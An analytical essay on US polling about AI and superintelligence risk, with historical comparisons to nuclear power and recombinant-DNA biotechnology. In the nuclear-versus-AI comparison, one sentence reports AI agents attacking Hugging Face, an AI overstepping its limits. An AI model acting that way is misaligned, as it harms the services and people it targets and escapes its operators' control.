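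The Politico poll also tested one accusation against the advocates, that AI executives' warnings are marketing meant to make their products seem more powerful. About half of respondents thought the executives sincerely believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, since people can distrust a company's leaders and still believe them when they admit that its product is dangerous.

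### Were the parties already moving apart?

In 2021, Pew found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties were level by 2025, and in June 2026 Democrats were the more concerned, by 56% to 49%. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

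Fear of extinction shows a similar pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a 2023 poll with a recent one. The share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the warnings had simply persuaded whoever heard them, conservatives should have become more worried too.

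Partisan cues may have contributed to this earlier split. Trump's administration has promoted AI since 2025, which may have made Democrats who dislike him more suspicious of the industry. But Republican concern had already fallen by four points between 2023 and 2024, before he returned to office, so his administration cannot have caused all of the split.

One poll suggests otherwise. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, based on a survey of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March 2026, reported that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%). The following month, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Many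 Republicans seem to have liked current AI but feared what it might become, so the party gap over AI in general is a poor guide to the gap over superintelligence.

Party is also a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. The personal characteristics in its model together explained only 8% of the variation.

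Other polls asked how serious the risks were or about the government's response. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done enough about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist from the week after Trump's posts. In AP-NORC's October survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

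| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | "Very concerned" about AI | 28% | 49% | 21 |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned about AI | 78% | 89% | 11 |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited | 49% | 56% | 7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done "too little" on AI | 58% | 80% | 22 |
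| Politico, from The Blaze, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% of Trump voters | 72% of Harris voters | 11 |
| Politico, from The Blaze, 13–15 September | Pause development | 44% of Trump voters | 58% of Harris voters | 14 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are "very serious" | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, from Boston 25 News, October | AI is developing "too fast" | About half | About three-quarters | About 25 |

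The table can't show whether the campaign divided the parties, because no question in it appears both before and after the campaign. The widest gaps between the parties come from the latest polls, but their size depends a good deal on which answers the pollster counts. In March the gap was 21 points when Quinnipiac counted only people who were "very concerned" and 11 when it added those who were "somewhat concerned". YouGov's 24-point gap in September came from a question about strong feelings, so it should be compared with the 21.

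Most Republicans and most Democrats still told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was important. They differed more over competing with China, which Republicans, like Trump, were more likely to treat as a priority. A few days after his posts, CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party lines.

### How could anyone measure the campaign's effect?

Forlini suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited the 63% figure from Politico's poll. A single poll cannot show growth, and this one's interviews began the day before Trump's posts.

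Measuring the effect would require asking the same question before and after 14 September and reporting the results by party. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life would work well. In March, 52% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats expected more harm than good. The national figure had hardly moved by the end of September, but a fall in one party could have cancelled out a rise in the other, so the calculation needs September figures for each party. Suppose, for illustration, that they were 47% for Republicans and 63% for Democrats.

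- Change among Republicans: 47 − 52 = −5 points
- Change among Democrats: 63 − 59 = +4 points
- Difference between the changes: −5 − 4 = −9 points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It uses the change among Democrats to estimate how Republicans would have changed if Trump had said nothing. The subtraction removes the effect of news that affected both parties equally, such as another accident with an AI agent. The result of −9 would mean that Republicans had become nine points less worried relative to Democrats.

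That result could be misleading, because real polls show that Republicans and Democrats were already moving in opposite directions before the campaign. Between 2023 and June 2026, concern in Pew's polls fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats, so the same calculation gives −20. Between 2025 and 2026 alone it gives −6, or about half a point a month. At that rate, about three of the nine points in the invented example would have appeared in the half-year between Quinnipiac's two polls even if Trump had no effect.

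Chance could easily account for the other six. If each poll included about 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, the margin of error on the final figure would be about 12 points either way, because it combines the errors of four estimates. Halving that margin would require polling about four times as many people.

Even with very large samples and a correction for the earlier trend, the calculation would not isolate the campaign's effect. Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay in the week before Trump's posts, and both men may have persuaded more Democrats than Republicans. Sanders and Casar were promoting their ban, and candidates in both parties were arguing about data centres before the midterm elections. All of this happened between the two polls and could have widened the gap between the parties.

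Democrats are also a poor comparison group because they heard Trump too. If dislike of him made them more worried after his attack, the subtraction would count their reaction as a change among Republicans. Some Republicans who are angry about AI may also start calling themselves independents, which would make the remaining Republicans look calmer even though nobody had changed their mind.

Politico's poll allows a cleaner comparison because Trump posted while it was under way. Someone with the raw data could compare the Trump voters who answered on 13 September with those who answered on the 15th. A long-term trend would explain little of any difference over two days. But early respondents may differ from later ones, and some Trump voters would not yet have heard about his post by the 15th.

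An even better test would be an experiment in which researchers give every participant the same short warning about superintelligence, then show a randomly chosen third Trump's remark that it is a hoax, another third Senator Cruz's remark that it is "scary as hell", and the rest neither. If Trump's remark lowered concern among Republicans and raised it among Democrats, that would be good evidence that his words can divide the parties. The responses to Cruz's remark would show whether a Republican can also raise concern within his own party. Researchers would still need other evidence of how many people paid attention to either man in September.

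### Does believing in the risk change votes?

People who agree that a danger exists may not care much about it, and even those who care may not let it decide their vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

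A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could change both numbers somewhat, but expecting extinction apparently made almost no difference to how high people ranked AI.

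Some of those voters may not have meant what they said. Others may have thought that extinction was far off or that no politician could prevent it, and voters can reasonably rank grocery prices above a danger that voting cannot affect. The survey also came three months before Coxon's resignation, and voters may now rank AI higher.

The issue can decide a vote only if the voter also thinks one candidate would handle it better. In October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, according to AP-NORC. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was 67%, but the question did not cover people's reasons. Some of those who disapproved wanted protection from superintelligence, and others were probably thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

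Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which, as he put it, robots come back and kill everybody. But his main worry about AI was that a line of self-driving trucks would take his job.

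## What does the history of nuclear energy suggest?

People who compare AI with nuclear power often conclude that public fear held back a useful technology. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, ended the growth of America's reactor fleet, and estimates that nuclear power could otherwise have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths. If the paper is right, people who spread alarm about AI could do enormous harm even if they are sincere.

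The American record supports only part of this lesson, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. Germany's record supports it better.

### Promotion came first

President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how hard the government then worked to create a nuclear power industry. Eisenhower doubted that companies would take part without large subsidies. A 1954 law let companies own reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered to lend them fuel and help pay for development. The law also made the AEC responsible for promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

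The public was friendly to nuclear power at first. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) cites a 1956 poll in which 69% of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20% were apprehensive. Data centres have not been that popular at any point in 2026. Attitudes became more mixed around 1960, when fallout from weapons tests made people worry about radiation from any source. The first local campaigns against reactors, in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California, compared the plants with fallout.

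Industry leaders thought the public misunderstood nuclear energy, so they and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for films, school lectures and exhibits. The AEC also started calling the "maximum credible accident" the "design basis accident". When critics gained influence in 1969, the AEC expanded its publicity again. Walker thinks this made the critics more believable, because they already objected to a regulator promoting reactors.

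### Gofman and Tamplin

The best-known insider critics worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the AEC funded. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran its biomedical programme, and the biophysicist Arthur Tamplin worked under him. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 375,000 American infants. Tamplin found this number far too high, but his own upper estimate was 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. He refused when an AEC official urged him to leave these figures out of his reply to Sternglass and send them to a technical journal instead.

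That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), 17,000 more people would get cancer annually. They asked for limits at least ten times stricter. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that the two men had extrapolated from much higher doses and that the whole population could never receive the maximum.

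The second objection was much stronger. For a population of about 203 million Americans, the estimate implies one extra cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive one rad, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection now assumes a similar risk. But few people lived near a reactor, and those who did received far less than the limit. One AEC commissioner estimated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year. Gofman and Tamplin were therefore roughly right about the danger of radiation but badly misleading about how much reactors would release.

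The AEC's commissioners decided not to restrict what the two men said in public. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman and Gofman's former teacher, thought firing them would backfire. But a manager at Livermore made Tamplin change a conference paper, and by July 1970 Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts. Walker, the historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, concluded that the staff cut was "retaliatory in intent and effect". He also faulted the two scientists for responding to criticism with abuse and presenting arguable opinions as fact.

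Their campaign still had results. Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* credits Gofman's Senate testimony with leading to the National Academy of Sciences' committee on radiation risk. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would effectively cut public exposure limits by a factor of 100, although its staff had begun work on stricter limits before the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks* says the affair also played a large part in the AEC's end in 1974, when Congress separated regulation from promotion.

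The industry kept growing despite the warnings. Utilities ordered 14 reactors in 1970, 21 in 1971, 38 in 1972 and 42 in 1973, the most in any year.

### When did the orders stop?

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts orders and cancellations for each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
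| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

US reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. Of the 124 US reactor cancellations up to 2003, 53 (43%) came before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) find a similar share, 40%, for 1960 to 2010, and warn against attributing changes in nuclear power's fortunes to famous accidents.

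Mass opposition does not explain the fall well. In June 1976, after orders had collapsed, Californians voted by about two to one against a ballot measure that could have shut down the state's reactors. To keep the measure from passing, the legislature had just enacted a milder law that blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in 1983, accepting that the state's purpose was economic. Decades later, the country still had no permanent repository. The law probably stopped few reactors in its early years, since utilities nationwide were ordering almost none, but a restriction that sounded temporary became close to permanent. The same could happen with the restriction proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

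The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, 12 weeks after the reactor started commercial service. It destroyed much of the core but released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Brookings (2016) calls it a turning point that convinced many Americans the technology was too complex for its operators. Koomey (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, notes that regulators granted no construction permits after 1979, and the accident probably ended some projects that were already struggling.

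But the number of reactors kept growing, because utilities completed many of the plants they had already started. The country had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 in 1990, when they produced more than twice as much electricity as in 1979. Poberejsky and Gex start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but utilities ever ordered only 259. Much of the loss that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to the accident therefore consists of plants that were never ordered.

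The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a United Nations-backed review later estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. The accident turned many Europeans against nuclear power, and Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. It could not have caused the collapse in American reactor orders, because American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978.

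### What made reactors a bad investment?

In the second half of 1974, utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects, citing worsening finances and lower expected demand, according to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Demand mattered because reactors take so long to build. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that American generating capacity grew from 102,000 to 480,000 megawatts between 1955 and 1975, or about 8% a year. At that rate, a country needs twice as much capacity after nine years. If growth slows to 3%, it needs only about 30% more, and a utility that began a large reactor nine years earlier may have no customers for it. Most of a reactor's cost also comes before it earns anything. With interest at 12%, a two-year delay adds about 25% to the debt.

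Some builders could not repay that debt. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington state defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds after postponing or cancelling four of its five reactors, according to Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug*.

Regulation also raised costs, though by how much is disputed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) analysed five decades of American data and found that "soft" factors such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987. It also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens with most manufactured goods. MIT News reported that changes in safety rules were only one of many causes of the excess cost.

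Public fear may have raised soft costs through regulation. If an inspector responding to public pressure demands changes halfway through construction, the builder needs more engineers and supervisors. No cost study fully rules out this effect. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) told Congress that some utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost under the same federal rules, so management must have mattered a good deal. The office listed public opposition as one of five financial risks, along with uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems and regulation.

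Opposition could still stop a particular plant. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, lists the Shoreham plant on Long Island, completed after 12 years at a cost of $4.2 billion, as a success of sorts. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required better evacuation plans, and local and state officials refused to take part in Shoreham's. The plant got its full licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

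### What is dread risk?

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards much more than others that kill more people. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the risk assessors ranked it 20th. The laypeople knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they expected many more deaths in a disastrous one.

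Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people choose to face it, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, since people who think a hazard is uncontrollable often also think it could be catastrophic. A method called factor analysis reduces such overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, describes two main ones from a larger set of hazards:

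- **Dread risk** combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits.
- **Unknown risk** combines hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, and slow to show their effects.

Nuclear power was rated close to the extreme for dread and fairly high for how unknown its risks seemed. Laypeople wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most, whereas experts' judgements of risk mostly followed annual deaths.

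In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, Slovic's group published its first ratings showing that people dreaded nuclear power. The accident seems to have confirmed an existing fear. The early samples were small, though, and included only 15 experts. Dread also did not always lead to opposition. California voters, for example, rejected restrictions on nuclear plants in 1976.

Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and not its name. This could mean that the name makes people irrational, or that they know something the figures leave out, such as who would have to live beside the plant or how far to trust the people who calculated the risk.

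### The churches asked for a moratorium

Most of the church statements against new reactors came in 1979, too late to have caused the fall in orders. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, an international religious peace group, called for a moratorium the day before the Three Mile Island accident. In April a Minnesota district of the American Lutheran Church asked for a halt until "the health and safety questions have been resolved", according to Christianity Today (1979).

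The National Council of Churches adopted a policy against nuclear power within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, whereas in October 2026 it left AI to conversation over breakfast. Its president said starting a new plant would violate the nuclear policy. Christianity Today's *NCC* (1979) also reports that industry officials had lobbied board members to weaken the policy, and that a member from Connecticut was worried because reactors supplied half the state's electricity.

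In the 1970s, energy advisers to the World Council of Churches discussed the ethics of reactors in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin. In July 1979, the council's conference on faith and science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for a moratorium on building nuclear plants and a major shift to renewable energy. The delegates had heard that the build-up of carbon dioxide was the most worrying hazard facing the planet, but they concluded that nuclear power could not do much to reduce it in the long term.

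That recommendation came from a conference and did not bind the member churches. In 2014 the World Council of Churches' central committee went further and issued a statement urging an "exodus" from both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, though it acknowledged that some churches were still undecided. Church bodies were much blunter about reactors than most denominations have so far been about superintelligence, perhaps because congregations could find themselves living next to a reactor.

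### Germany closed working reactors

Germany is the best case for the usual lesson. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the German government immediately shut almost half of its reactors and set a 2022 deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already planned a phase-out, but the accident brought closures forward. The plants were already built, so the construction costs that stopped American projects don't explain the closures.

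*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the nuclear plants had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of that from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Together, these figures imply a value of around $7.6 million per death, and the total depends heavily on that value.

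In the published version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. Much of the harm came from the order of closure, and the phase-out would have caused far fewer deaths if Germany had shut its coal plants first.

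France, by contrast, committed to a large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil embargo, and its state-owned utility built a few standard designs repeatedly. Lanouette reports that reactors supplied about half of the country's electricity by the mid-1980s. France had protests too, and a demonstrator died in a clash with police at the Creys-Malville site in 1977. But a single state-backed utility could borrow more easily than dozens of American companies, and opponents had fewer courts and local officials who could delay a project. Fear alone is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to a technology, because the outcome also depends on who pays for it and who can block it.

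### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear accidents happen at a specific place and time. People could see Three Mile Island's cooling towers on television and work out how far away they lived. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face produced nothing to photograph and forced nobody from home, so a similar accident may frighten fewer people or go unnoticed. But as with nuclear power, the rules that follow an AI accident can matter more than the accident itself. Evacuation planning rules, for example, gave Long Island's officials a way to stop the Shoreham nuclear plant.

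Military and civilian uses are even harder to separate in AI than in nuclear energy, because the same AI model can help both a bank and an army, while a reactor needs a further step to yield bomb material. According to Brookings, opponents of reactors linked them to bombs, and India's progress towards a weapon strengthened their case, although the industry insisted that no country had made a bomb with material diverted from a commercial plant. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* suggests that nuclear power never fully escaped its military side. However, many people use AI themselves, and that familiarity may reduce their dread of it. In a 1965 poll that Walker cites, 60.5% of residents near New York's Indian Point reactor viewed nuclear power favourably, compared with 45.3% in Atlanta, which had no reactor.

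Data centres, like reactors, are large, expensive and fixed in place, so neighbours can try to block them. Blocking a reactor prevents the electricity it would have produced, but an AI company that loses one site can train its model at another, perhaps abroad, and copy the finished model to any suitable computer. Local opposition is therefore likely to affect where AI companies build more than whether anyone develops superintelligence. If the American nuclear pattern repeats, falling demand or nervous investors would slow construction more than protests would.

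Coxon's case resembles Gofman and Tamplin's because in both, insiders seemed to know things that outsiders could not. But twenty-nine radiation experts signed a petition defending the existing standards against Gofman and Tamplin, whereas several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. The AEC's experience is a warning against punishing such people. Its scientific case was fairly good, but many people stopped listening to it after it took away Tamplin's staff. The episode also suggests that an insider can be wrong about the size of a danger and still prompt useful reform.

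The comparison is weakest for the worst case, because a reactor accident can kill thousands of people and ruin a region but cannot end humanity. Jarvis and colleagues could call Germany's decision a mistake because reactors and coal plants both have long records of accidents and pollution. Superintelligence has no record, and estimates of its danger vary too widely to support a similar calculation. Germany's experience lends some weight to Andreessen's objection that slowing a technology can also cause deaths, but it does not show that fear of AI is excessive.

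Support for nuclear power has since recovered. Gallup found 54% of Americans opposed to it in 2016 and 61% in favour in 2025. The industry has recovered much more slowly. Tennessee's Watts Bar 2 reactor opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began, and the two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant ran far over budget, Origins reports. AI is now one reason to want more reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

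## What does the history of biotechnology suggest?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their own experiments, although those experiments had never harmed anyone. Most of the profession complied. Nothing comparable happened in nuclear energy, where many radiation experts sided against Gofman and Tamplin. It has not happened in AI so far either, since the laboratory staff who signed the July letter on AI did not stop building it. The biologists' pause is therefore a good test of the common fear that publicising a hypothetical danger will burden a useful technology with rules that nobody can later remove.

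That mostly did not happen to the biologists. Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops and America's limits on embryo research lasted much longer.

### The warning of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about this from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant but backed away from the *E. coli* work, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

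Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier method, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Researchers began calling Berg for materials. Some described "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked about the danger, he found they had not thought about it.

The letter that Berg and ten others published in 1974 covered two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, to write safety rules, and called for an international meeting.

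About 150 scientists came to that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of quarrelling about which experiments were dangerous. The question was hard to settle because the experiments the scientists feared were also the ones most likely to show whether the fear was justified. Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH during most of the controversy that followed, so he is hardly neutral, but he worked partly from tape recordings of the sessions.

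The organisers got round this by matching precautions to their best guess about the hazard. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories, later graded from P1 to P4, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. On the last evening, lawyers explained how injured people might sue the scientists, which seems to have made the participants take the decision more seriously. The next day they approved the plan, with only four or five voting against it, and the seven-month pause ended. Cohen and James Watson were among the opponents, though both had signed the 1974 letter.

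The organisers had limited the agenda to safety. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that biologists should not decide such matters without the public, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists had made public policy in private.

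### The Cambridge hearings

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, schoolchildren sang "This Land is Your Land" and one official came dressed as the American flag. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows Mayor Alfred Vellucci telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because laypeople did not understand their abbreviations. He had also warned, according to Time's *Doomsday*, that something "such as a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory.

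Vellucci also asked better questions. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) quotes him asking whether the work would be safer in a remote P4 laboratory than in one of the most crowded cities in the country. He also asked what would go down the drains. Both questions had reassuring answers, but nobody at Asilomar had given them to the people living near the research.

In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. It also set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. In a letter to councillors, the city manager said he had rejected a proposal to combine supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens (City of Cambridge, 1976).

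The residents visited laboratories, watched a debate between two Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They then recommended letting the research continue with some extra precautions. In February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. When that failed, he voted for the board's rules, which made the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance prohibited P4 work but was otherwise only slightly stricter than the NIH's rules. It still annoyed scientists, including David Baltimore of MIT, one of the Asilomar organisers, who complained to his provost that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed.

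Within a few years, companies were seeking the rules out. When Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, looked for an American site in 1980, it turned out that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen negotiated a new one anyway, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and wanted to know the conditions in advance. A competitor, the Genetics Institute, had first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, and Somerville began to consider a ban. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", and then "don't worry I want you here".

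By 2024, 90 communities around Boston had rules of this kind, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), which covers a restaging of the hearing, credits the original with preparing the way for the industry. That is probably too generous, since firms wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Californian companies did well in towns that regulated them lightly. But the rules clearly did not drive the industry away, and Scheffler makes a good case that they protected it from sudden changes in public mood.

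### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Non-biologists would have held six of the commission's 11 seats.

Many researchers had asked Congress for a national law, hoping to avoid a different set of rules in every town. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that they turned against the Senate bill once they saw it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard supported a House bill until an amendment weakened its provision overriding local rules. David Sacks also wanted a federal AI law partly to avoid different rules in different places.

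Kennedy dropped his bill under pressure from scientists, and Congress enacted none of the others. By then, researchers had completed more than 250 studies without any sign of harm, and in 1978 scientists used the technique to make human insulin. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. Parts of the rules were still in force when Fredrickson wrote, but they no longer held up much research.

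Publicising the danger therefore brought biologists a seven-month pause, about four years of strict rules and a great deal of time in hearings, but no lasting federal restriction.

### What the scientists said afterwards

Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. In 1977 Berg told a television interviewer that he did not know what he would do if he had to choose again, and he wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He grew prouder of it with age. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thinks things would have gone much worse if the scientists had kept quiet.

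Baltimore's claim is impossible to check, because there is no comparison case in which biologists said nothing. Watson's is easier to assess. In the years after 1980, the NIH was funding over 1,000 projects, nearly all with minimal precautions, and the epidemic that people had feared never came. The lack of accidents before 1978 is much weaker evidence, because laboratories were taking precautions against them. Watson was right about the size of the danger, but no one, including him, had good grounds for knowing it in 1974.

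According to *Time*, the scientists had increased the fear they meant to calm. They surely made it more credible. But *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that the phrase "genetic engineering" already had sinister associations in the press of the early 1970s, so the scientists did not create the fear from nothing.

### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004 because several governments refused to support new approvals, though no law required the halt. In June 1999, five of these governments, including France and Italy, said they would keep refusing until Europe had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

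Genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe at a bad time for the companies selling them. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. That autumn American ships began delivering soya to Europe with GM beans mixed in, so shoppers who wanted to avoid them could not. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society later judged his work flawed, but supermarkets were soon removing GM ingredients from their own products. In 1999 Belgium discovered dioxins, which are highly toxic, in animal feed.

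Mad cow disease and the dioxins were unrelated to genetic modification, but they mattered because the officials vouching for GM food belonged to the same system as those who had vouched for beef.

The United States is a useful comparison because it also had scares over GM crops. In 1999, researchers at Cornell reported that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch caterpillars in the laboratory. The next year, GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Neither episode led to a moratorium. American regulators had decided in 1992 to judge GM foods by much the same standards as other foods, and by 2001 GM varieties covered about two-thirds of the country's soya fields.

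Trust in regulators probably explains part of the difference, but Europe and the United States differed in other ways too. A minority of European governments could hold up an approval, while nobody in Washington had a comparable veto. American farmers were already making money from the crops when the argument began. European shoppers had little to gain from soya modified mainly to make weeds easier to kill, so they lost little by refusing it.

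The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU brought in its labelling and tracing rules and then, in May 2004, approved a GM sweetcorn for import. This formally ended the moratorium after less than six years, but European farmers still grow very little GM produce apart from one type of maize, mostly in Spain. A 2015 law allowed countries to opt out of growing GM crops, and more than half did. Meanwhile, European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

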